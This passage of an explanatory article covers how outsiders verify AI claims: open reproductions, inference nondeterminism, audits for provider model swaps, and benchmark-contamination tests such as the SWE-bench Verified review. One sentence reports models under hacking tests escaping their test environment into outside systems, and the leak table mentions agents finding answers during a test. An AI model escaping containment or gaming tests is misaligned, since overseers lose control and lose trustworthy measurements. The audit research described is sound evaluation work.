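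R1 made it much harder to dismiss o1's scores as an artifact of secret testing. It confirmed that a language model can reason at about o1's level, and that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can take a strong base model most of the way to that level. Whether OpenAI used the same method remains unknown, because different methods can produce the same score and OpenAI has never published enough for anyone to compare them.

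R1's independence from OpenAI's models was also disputed. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. During *Nature*'s review, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model included text from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out copying, but thought other laboratories' attempts showed that R1's method worked well enough without it.

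Outsiders could not settle this from DeepSeek's release, which left out the training data and training code. Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to fill in the missing parts. In May 2025 it released a model with 7 billion weights that performed about as well as a small model from DeepSeek. Both models had learned by imitating R1's answers, so this repeated the easiest part of DeepSeek's work but not the reinforcement learning on the large model.

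### What fully open models add

Because Olmo 3 is fully open, other researchers could in principle repeat all of its training. They can also run controls that they can't run with R1. Ettinger and colleagues removed test questions from the training data and then gave the model random rewards instead of true ones. Its scores did not improve, unlike those in the earlier spurious-reward experiments on models with undisclosed data. The Olmo result strengthens the evidence that true rewards teach a model something.

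Olmo is less useful for learning what the largest commercial models can do. Its developers compared it mainly with open-weight models of similar size, and it has only 32 billion weights, while R1 has 671 billion. Researchers can use Olmo to establish that a training method works and why, but they can infer little from its failures about whether a much larger closed model would also fail.

In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the best closed models on sale. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. The gap can still be large on particular tests, such as the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. An open model can therefore often match a closed company's claim within a year, but rarely while the claim is still news. R1 appeared about four months after the preview of o1. Anyone with enough hardware can still run R1, while endoflife.date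 lists o1 among the models that OpenAI shut down in October 2026.

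## Measuring whether a hosted model stays the same

A researcher who asks a closed model the same question on Monday and on Friday may get two different answers, even while the model is still on sale. The difference alone doesn't show that the provider changed anything, because answers vary for three reasons.

| Cause | What differs between two requests | What removes the difference |
|---|---|---|
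| Random sampling | Which token the sampling rule happens to pick | Temperature zero |
| Numerical variation | Tiny rounding errors, which depend on how busy the server is | Special serving software, which only the provider can install |
| Change by the provider | Weights, system prompt, filters or serving software | Nothing the user can do |

Random sampling and rounding make a model's answers vary around a fairly stable average, which a researcher can estimate by asking the same question many times. A change by the provider can shift that average.

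### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

At temperature zero, the model always picks the likeliest token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. It often doesn't, even when researchers run an open-weight model on their own machines. Computers do this arithmetic in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions:

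(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Writing 10²⁰ + 0.1 exactly takes 22 digits, but the usual format keeps about 16, so in the first line the computer rounds the 0.1 away before it subtracts.

A language model computes its internal numbers by adding up thousands of products, with small rounding errors that depend on the order of addition. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed that this order can change with the number of inputs processed together, called the batch size. When they computed one row of a multiplication alone and then as part of a large batch, the results differed. A common explanation had been that a chip's many cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but when they repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a chip, they got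 exactly the same result each time.

Providers process many users' requests together in batches to use their chips efficiently. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself, but in a small one the software often splits each sum among several cores to use them all. Adding up the partial results changes the order of the additions, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

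The rounding errors usually don't change the text. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. Horace He and his colleagues gave an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

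The team then rewrote the parts of the software that do the additions so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short replies on a smaller model. The developers of SGLang, a popular open program for serving models, have since built on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

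Researchers can now get repeatable output from an open-weight model if they accept slower replies and keep the same hardware and software, since changing either can still change the rounding. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan et al. (2025) measured how outputs diverge across hardware and number formats, and offered software that stores weights in a compact 16-bit format but does the arithmetic in more precise 32-bit. Users of a closed model can't apply either remedy, so they have to treat some variation as part of the measurement.

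### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By July 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March, and a widely shared study seemed to confirm it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks, including deciding whether a number is prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the first version of the paper, GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 numbers correctly in March and only 2.4% in June.

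Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that all 500 numbers were prime. They ran the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task, and that a change in the default answer had looked like a loss of ability.

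A program that gives the same answer for every number shows the problem with the first test. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the last column gives their new results.

| | 500 primes only | 500 primes and 500 composites |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% |

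The June version did behave almost exactly like the program that always answers "composite", giving that answer 98.7% of the time. But the March version's 84% accuracy is well above guessing, so it seems to have had some ability. If it again got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right too. The two teams probably disagree because they tested different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5 and are easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, which left only the hardest 5% or so of composites.

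The revised paper also better explains what changed. Chen and colleagues told both the March and June versions of GPT-4 to think step by step. This raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, and its replies averaged 638 characters. The June version answered at once instead, in an average of 4 characters, so the instruction made almost no difference to its accuracy. The same thing happened when the researchers asked how many "happy" numbers a short range contained. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1, as with 13 (1² + 3² = 10, then 1² + 0² = 1). From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its replies shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10.

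It is less clear how much the March version was reasoning. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, it listed the primes it needed to check and stated that none of them divided the number, but showed no division. Narayanan and Kapoor call this pretending. Chen and colleagues read eight such replies and judged the logic mostly sound, with slips such as the claim that 3 does not divide 4,323. Some of the steps were clearly for show, but the 24-point gain from the step-by-step instruction would be hard to explain if all of them were.

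Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that a model's abilities come mostly from its main training run, which companies rarely repeat, while its behaviour depends on fine-tuning, which they do often. An ability that seems to have vanished may therefore return with a different prompt. They also applied this argument to the paper's programming test, where the June version lost points for adding text around its code and nobody checked whether the code was correct. They agreed that this is little comfort to someone whose prompt has stopped working.

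Both sides compared two snapshots that OpenAI sold under different dates. The study therefore showed how much two versions of "GPT-4" could differ, but not that a dated snapshot had changed or that OpenAI had made the model worse to save money. OpenAI denied doing so, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting it had.

### Comparing an API with an authentic copy

A benchmark is a slow and expensive way to find out whether a model has changed, and two different models can get the same score. Statisticians have a more direct approach, the two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted it to language models. They collected replies from an API and from a copy of the model that they trusted, and measured how similar two replies to the same prompt were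 by counting the positions where both had the same character. They then computed

D = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the API set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

If two replies from the same source match in 12 positions on average, and two replies from different sources match in 9, then D = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the API serves the authentic model, D should be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain a D of 6, a researcher can pool the replies, split them randomly into two sets, recompute D, and repeat this many times. If almost none of the random splits gives a value as high as 6, the sources probably differ.

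In trials where Gao and colleagues knew whether a model had been altered, their test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time with about 10 replies per prompt. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The team then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, offered by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Meta had published the weights of all four models. The test flagged 11 of the 31 versions, while chance alone should produce fewer than one false alarm at the error rate the team set. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

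Every version from Perplexity failed. Its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its replies were also less varied than the original's, so Perplexity may have changed the sampling settings rather than swapped the model. For example, the paper prints three replies to a prompt to continue a passage about a book of film interviews, and all three give the publisher as St. Martin's Press and the year as 1988. Flagged services were not always less accurate. Together AI, which passed every test, was co-founded by Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The team also released its code so that others could run the same audit.

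Later researchers have made such tests more sensitive. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare each reply from the API with many replies from an authentic copy. According to *DiFR* (2025), the copy typically supplies 100 replies per prompt, and when the replies are ranked by probability, the API's reply should be equally likely to fall anywhere among them. If the API's replies keep landing near one end, something has changed. Zhu and colleagues designed their queries to look like ordinary traffic because a dishonest provider could recognize a test and send only those questions to the real model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies that trick and another, in which the provider sends only some of its customers' requests to a cheaper model.

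Honest providers make this harder because they often set their own temperature, add a default system prompt or penalize repeated words, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that once its developers set both earlier tests to tolerate such differences, neither could detect a provider that sent 10% of 200 requests to another model. An unusual setting shifts all the replies, while a substitute model produces a few odd ones, so API-TAIL adjusts a single temperature to fit the whole set and then counts the replies that are still very unlikely under the named model.

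The method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest services, and in 13 of 16 trials it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution. But it failed completely when the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, served by Qwen's developer with default settings. So it can catch careless or greedy providers more easily than one that keeps running an old version without disclosing it.

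All these tests need the weights of the authentic model, which outsiders don't have for GPT, Claude or Gemini. They can still compare today's replies with those they collected from the same API last month, a use Gao and colleagues suggest for their test. This can show that the system changed in between, but not whether either version was the one the company had tested and announced.

### Watching closed models for changes

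*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to test promises like OpenAI's that a dated snapshot will not change, at least for models whose API returns some token probabilities. Every hour, the team sent each model the letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. For GPT-4.1, these values varied between requests, but their average stayed steady for two weeks, as expected from rounding errors. The team therefore looked for lasting shifts in the average.

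One study monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The table lists some of the providers.

| Provider | Hosted models | Combined years of watching | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
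| All ten | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

This is the best public evidence that OpenAI keeps its promise. Surprisingly, 34 of the 37 changes were in open-weight models. Publishing the weights keeps a model stable only for people who run it themselves. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

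OpenAI's models may have changed even though the team detected no changes. The team counted a change only if the logarithms of the probabilities shifted by more than 1 on average, so probabilities typically had to rise or fall by a factor of about 2.7. Zero detections in 6.9 years of monitoring is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 large changes per model per year. The ten providers monitored did not include Anthropic or Google.

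Most APIs don't return probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a test that needs only text. They search for very short prompts to which a model at temperature zero sometimes gives one first word and sometimes another, because the two are practically tied. Such a tie is extremely sensitive to changes in the model. If a small change to the weights gives one word a lead of 0.01 in the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, the odds at temperature 1 become 1.01 to 1, which nobody would notice. At temperature 0.001, they become about 22,000 to 1, and the other word almost never appears.

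The team used up to five such prompts per model and asked each one three times a day. If nothing has changed and the two words are equally likely, all three answers to one prompt will match a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts on the same day only about once in 1,000 days. In 23 days, the test detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 hosted models, mostly cheap ones. A public notice from Together AI confirmed that one of these changes occurred because the company had begun sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion, even when a program asked for the old model by its exact name.

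The text-only test fails when the provider hides a model's reasoning, because the researcher can't see the first word the model generates. This is a serious gap, since the most capable closed models reason before answering and their providers usually hide at least part of that reasoning.

A snapshot's name also gives little information about the system that runs the model. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and Anthropic traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), adds that one of them also affected Claude Opus 3, a much older model. A researcher who tested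 Opus 3 in those weeks could have reported the correct version but measured answers degraded by the bug.

Hidden system prompts can change just as suddenly. Three times in 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt, twice because of what xAI called rogue employees and once because of a bad update. For most closed chat products, outsiders have no prompt text to compare before and after a change. Michaelov and colleagues name Claude as one of the few products whose makers publish any part of the system prompt. The monitoring tests can detect a new system prompt, but they can't distinguish it from a change in weights or chips.

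### What researchers can still do with a hosted model

Researchers can make changes to a provider's system easier to notice by reporting the exact version and the date of every request. Readers can then check the results against incident notices such as Anthropic's.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend reporting repeated runs as a distribution, which shows how much the score varies when nothing has changed. Suppose five runs in March score 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82%, an average of 80% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. A score of 77% in June could plausibly be chance, but a score of 71% is very unlikely to be, and the researcher should look for a cause. If the March team had published only a single score of 82%, a reader could not judge whether the drop to 77% was within normal variation.

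A model's score can stay the same across runs even when its answers change, because it may get different questions wrong each time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that even a few changed labels can alter a study's conclusion if they fall on influential cases, so they advise researchers to repeat the final analysis as well as the labelling.

The timing of the repeats matters too. Thirty runs in one afternoon measure the variation from random sampling and rounding but can miss a change the provider makes the next week. A researcher comparing two prompts should alternate between them so that any change affects both. Testing one prompt in May and the other in June would mix up the effect of the prompt with the effect of any update in between.

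For a longer project, a researcher can set aside control questions unrelated to the study, such as the 25 prompts that Gao and colleagues used, with 10 short replies to each. Asking them at the start and end of the project and running the two-sample test on the replies would cost little on most models. If the test finds a difference, the researcher can rerun part of the study before publishing, if the snapshot is still available.

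## Testing for exam questions in undisclosed training data

A hosted model that never changes can still get a misleading score if its training data included the test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand, so that their scores alone can't distinguish them. Anyone can check a fully open model by searching its training data for the questions, but only the company can do this for a closed model.

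### How test questions reach a model

Most benchmarks are public, and people copy the questions into papers, code repositories and forum posts. Companies then collect these pages when they scrape the web for training data. Developers commonly remove training text that shares long runs of words with a known test, but this filtering can fail. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) cites the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, where a bug let some test material through.

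Rewording a question also gets it past such a filter. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a model with 13 billion weights to GPT-4's level. Translated questions can get through too. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists solution fragments, discussions and synthetic data among the material that can remain after developers delete the exact questions.

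*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many reworded duplicates of test questions in Olmo 3's public training data, despite the developers' strong efforts to filter them out. In controlled experiments, training on such duplicates raised a model's accuracy on a reasoning test called MuSR by up to 22 percentage points, while its score on a comparison test stayed flat. Outsiders can't check whether companies with closed models filter their training data better or worse than this.

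Researchers also leak test data themselves when they evaluate models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what people typed into the ChatGPT website but not, from March 2023, on what they sent through the API. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024) reviewed studies of ChatGPT and GPT-4 from late November 2022 to early October 2023. It found 255 papers, of which 212 were relevant, and researchers had used the website in 90 of those (42%). They had given OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, including 142 datasets almost in full. Some prompts included the correct answers. Some of the datasets were unpublished, so OpenAI may have been the only organization besides their creators to have them.

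Only 5.6% of the 4.7 million samples, or about 264,000, came from portions that the papers identified as test or development questions. Most came from datasets that researchers had used whole. When a paper didn't give a sample size, Balloccu and colleagues usually assumed that the researchers had used the whole dataset. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company trained on any of the samples. Balloccu and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT's score on a benchmark it had already been given rose after updates, but a generally better model would also have scored higher.

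Angulo and colleagues sort leaks by what reaches the model. Keeping a test private prevents only the leak in the first row of this table.

| What reaches the model | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The question, even reworded or translated | Someone posts a benchmark online | Keeping the test private |
| The documents behind the question | Published case reports that experts used to write a genetics test | Questions that combine several sources |
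| A later outcome | A forecasting question about something that has since happened | Questions still unresolved at the end of training |
| A familiar pattern | A new word problem built on an old template | Changing names and numbers, or adding irrelevant facts |
| An answer found during the test | A coding agent finds the fix in a project's version history | Isolating the test and reading the agent's transcript |

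Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and into outside systems. Accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. Angulo and colleagues want everyone who reports a score to list which of these leaks they have ruled out, and to write "unknown" where they can't tell. Outside evaluators will often have to write "unknown" when only the company can search the training data.

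### Asking the model to finish a question

The simplest way to check whether a test question leaked into a model's training data is to give the model the beginning of the question and ask it to continue. If it writes the rest of a long, distinctive question word for word, the question was almost certainly in its training data. This needs only text output, so researchers can try it on any closed model. However, Balloccu and colleagues point out that a model might fail to finish a question it was trained on. Some products block output that closely matches their training data, and a model can benefit from a leaked question without memorizing it well enough to reproduce it.

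In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) developed a more sensitive text-only method. They give the model the start of a document and check whether it predicts the next token correctly. Then they put excerpts from three similar documents before this text and ask again. The excerpts usually help a model predict a document it has never seen, but tend to interfere with its recall of one it has memorized. With a small open model, they corrected 10 predictions and spoiled 1 in a new patent, but corrected 2 and spoiled 11 in a patent from its training data.

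Lau and colleagues tested the method on 11 open models with known training data. When they compared a dataset that a model was trained on with one that it wasn't, the method scored the first higher about 95% of the time, compared with 73% for a method based on reciting passages. It mostly failed on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to reply as assistants instead of continuing the text, and gave the right token only about 1% of the time. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models showed no clear difference between well-known datasets and ones from 2026. Their training data may still have included the well-known datasets, because a strong model predicts familiar kinds of text so well that the excerpts change few of its answers. The method also requires an API that lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply, and some providers have withdrawn this feature.

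### Comparing old questions with new ones

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date and can't include questions that people wrote later. Suppose a model gets 80% of 200 older questions right and 60% of 200 questions from after its cutoff. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 4.5 percentage points,

so a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. But the new questions may simply be harder, as OpenAI suggested about some of the newer flaws in its ExploitBench comparison. An older model, with a cutoff before both sets, can help separate the explanations. If it also drops by 20 points, the new questions are probably harder. If it does equally well on both sets, the newer model probably benefited from having seen the old questions.

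The comparison needs a known cutoff date, which the developers of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have not specified. It also needs enough new questions, and these become old as companies train new models. The creators of SWE-bench, the large collection of programming problems that SWE-bench Verified comes from, reported that difficulty did not correlate with the date when programmers fixed each bug. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites this as one reason to think contamination has a limited effect. But SWE-bench came out in 2023, so the finding applies to the models of that time. Current models have later cutoffs, and SWE-bench has no problems newer than those cutoffs to compare.

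Another option is to write a new test that closely resembles an old one. GSM8k is a popular set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The team matched the two sets on the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

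They then checked that the new problems were similar to the old ones. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Others solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models too old to have been trained on GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. With test sets of this size and scores around 80%, the standard error of the difference is only about 1.6 points. Scores dropped consistently for Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. Even the models whose scores dropped could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

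A model may score lower on a newly written twin of a test even if the original never leaked into its training data. Models that gave the GSM8k questions a higher probability tended to drop more, but the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems, or picked whichever version of their model did best on GSM8k. A model can also show no drop despite having trained on test questions. The public training data of the Llemma mathematics models included a few GSM8k problems, yet those models did about as well on the twin. The strongest commercial models may also have seen GSM8k but become good enough at arithmetic that it no longer mattered. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. If a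 model shows no drop, someone who only wants to know whether it can do school arithmetic can trust its GSM8k score, whether or not it saw the questions.

### The ordering test

Oren and colleagues found a way to detect a leak without writing new questions. Benchmarks usually come as a file with the questions in a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may learn that order. The model can then give the file a higher probability in its published order than in other orders.

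If a test is published with five questions in an arbitrary order, those questions can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. A researcher joins the questions into one text for each arrangement and measures the probability the model assigns to each text. If the model was not trained on the test, the published order is no more likely than any other to get the highest probability, so the chance that it ranks first is 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. If it does rank first, the researcher has fairly strong evidence that the model was trained on the questions in that order.

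A test with 1,000 questions has far too many orders to try, so researchers compare the published order with a random sample of shuffled ones:

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one) / (1 + number of shuffled orders tried).

p is roughly the probability that the published order would score this well by chance. With 99 shuffles it can't go below 0.01, however strong the leak. Oren and colleagues avoid this limit by splitting the test into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions. In each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order, then check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. A small preference for the published order can give an extremely low p if it recurs across many blocks.

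To test the method, the team trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on text that included ten test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times in the training data and none of the three that appeared once. In further experiments, detection became reliable at around four copies. The team then applied the method to several open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence of widespread leaks. The strongest sign of a leak was Mistral 7B's result on a science test (p = 0.001), but the team called it borderline because they had run so many comparisons.

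The ordering test can miss a leak if the training data contained the questions only once, in a different order or paraphrased. It can also raise a false alarm if the published order was never arbitrary, for instance because the questions are numbered. Oren and colleagues describe the models as black boxes because the test needs neither the weights nor the training data, but it does need the probability of text that the researcher supplies. The current APIs for GPT, Claude and Gemini don't return this, so the detection method with the best guarantee against false alarms can't be used on the models whose training data are most secret.

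Other probability-based methods look for individual questions to which the model assigns suspiciously high probability. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that this signal can be weak in modern models, and that small changes in wording can change the result. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, adds that fine-tuning on human feedback can erase the signal.

An undetected leak can raise scores with little training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a small Qwen model fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. Training on 1.2 million ordinary examples produced a higher average, 61.2%, but took almost 90 times as much data as the contaminated run.

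### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard way to compare coding models. Each problem is a real bug from one of 12 public Python projects, so the bug report and the human programmer's fix are both online. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

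The first was faulty problems. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not consistently solve them, and the engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of those reviewed. The scoring software often rejected correct fixes. For example, one problem required a function named exactly "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the bug report.

The second was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, while a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a problem and its fix from little more than an ID number. These examples show that all three models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI published no count, so we can't tell from them how often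 this happened or how many points it added.

The two problems can also combine. A model that remembers an unstated requirement can pass a faulty task that an equally skilled model without that memory would fail. GPT-5.2's reasoning on one such task mentioned a setting that was not in the bug report's request but was required by the scoring software, and linked it to a later release of the project.

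This makes very high scores hard to interpret. The 59.4% corresponds to about 82 problems that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's score for Claude Mythos 5 as 95.5%. If that score covers all 500 problems, Mythos 5 must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. The model may have memorized the missing details in training or inferred them from the style of the surrounding code, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too pessimistic.

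Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much models depend on familiar code. They disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering code, rewriting the code around each bug without fixing it, and rewording the bug report. Django's "QuerySet", for instance, might become "LedgerSuite". The programs behaved the same way as before, and the researchers still used the original tests to check whether a fix was correct.

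| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 problems with the strongest signs of a leak) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming caused most of the loss in the three models for which the team tested each change separately. But the models could have lost familiarity with the project rather than access to remembered answers, since a programmer who had used Django for years would also work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it.

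Chen and colleagues argue that the disguise doesn't itself make problems harder, because GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% of 110 newer problems with or without it. That sample is too small to settle the matter. The disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes on SWE-bench Verified by about a quarter, and a similar reduction on the newer problems would have meant only four or five fewer solved.

Other studies also find that models have an advantage on these problems. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites one in which models named the file containing the bug up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% for other projects. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed problems that its software flagged as contaminated. The success rates of the top ten entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard then fell by up to 11.8%, which would lower a score of 80% to about 71%. On the related Multi-SWE-bench,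 they fell by up to 55.9%. Leaks therefore seem to have inflated SWE-bench Verified scores noticeably, but they don't account for most of what these models can do.

### Company checks and private tests

Anthropic still reports SWE-bench Verified results and argues that memorization does not explain its gains. *SWE-bench*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how a Claude model estimated the probability that each fix was memorized by looking for copied code and distinctive comments, while discounting similarities that any competent programmer would produce. According to *Section 6* of the summary, the results held up however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious fixes. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination.

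This evidence is useful, and the decision to leave out a test makes it more credible. But a search for copied code can miss a model that has memorized an unstated requirement and writes its own code to meet it. Outsiders who had the model's fixes could repeat the comparison without seeing any training data, because the human fixes are already public.

To replace SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose 1,865 problems come from public, held-out and commercial code, according to Tessl's *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro than in Verified. Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit found about 30% of the problems broken. It now wants experienced programmers to write new tests specifically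 for models, and it has praised GDPVal, a test in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers.

Keeping a test private makes it harder to train on the questions, but it also prevents readers from checking the test. Engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems and the scoring code. If a private test has similar faults, outsiders depend on its owner to find them. Outsiders also need to know who has seen the questions, which became an issue with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded. And a private test is no longer entirely private once someone runs it on a closed model, because the questions have to go to the company's servers.

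Zhang and colleagues handled this sensibly with GSM1k. They published 50 sample problems, promised to release their testing code, and kept extra problems that they never sent to any company, in case the main set leaked. They committed to publishing the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. This plan keeps the questions secret while they are most useful for testing, and eventually lets other researchers check them for mistakes.

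## Announced scores compared with independent re-tests

Outsiders with access to both a model and a test can run the test themselves and compare their score with the company's. If theirs is lower, the company may have reported a false number, used more generous settings, or tested a different model from the one it later sold under the same name. Sometimes the company's score is accurate but the company ranks it against a weak comparison group, which is roughly what happened with GPT-4's bar exam.

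### GPT-4 on the bar exam

OpenAI based its "top 10%" claim on a simulation of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 points, with 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice questions and 140 out of 200 on the essays. Fast Company Middle East gives the states' pass marks as 260 to 272, so GPT-4 passed comfortably. The ranking got more attention than the pass, as in ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

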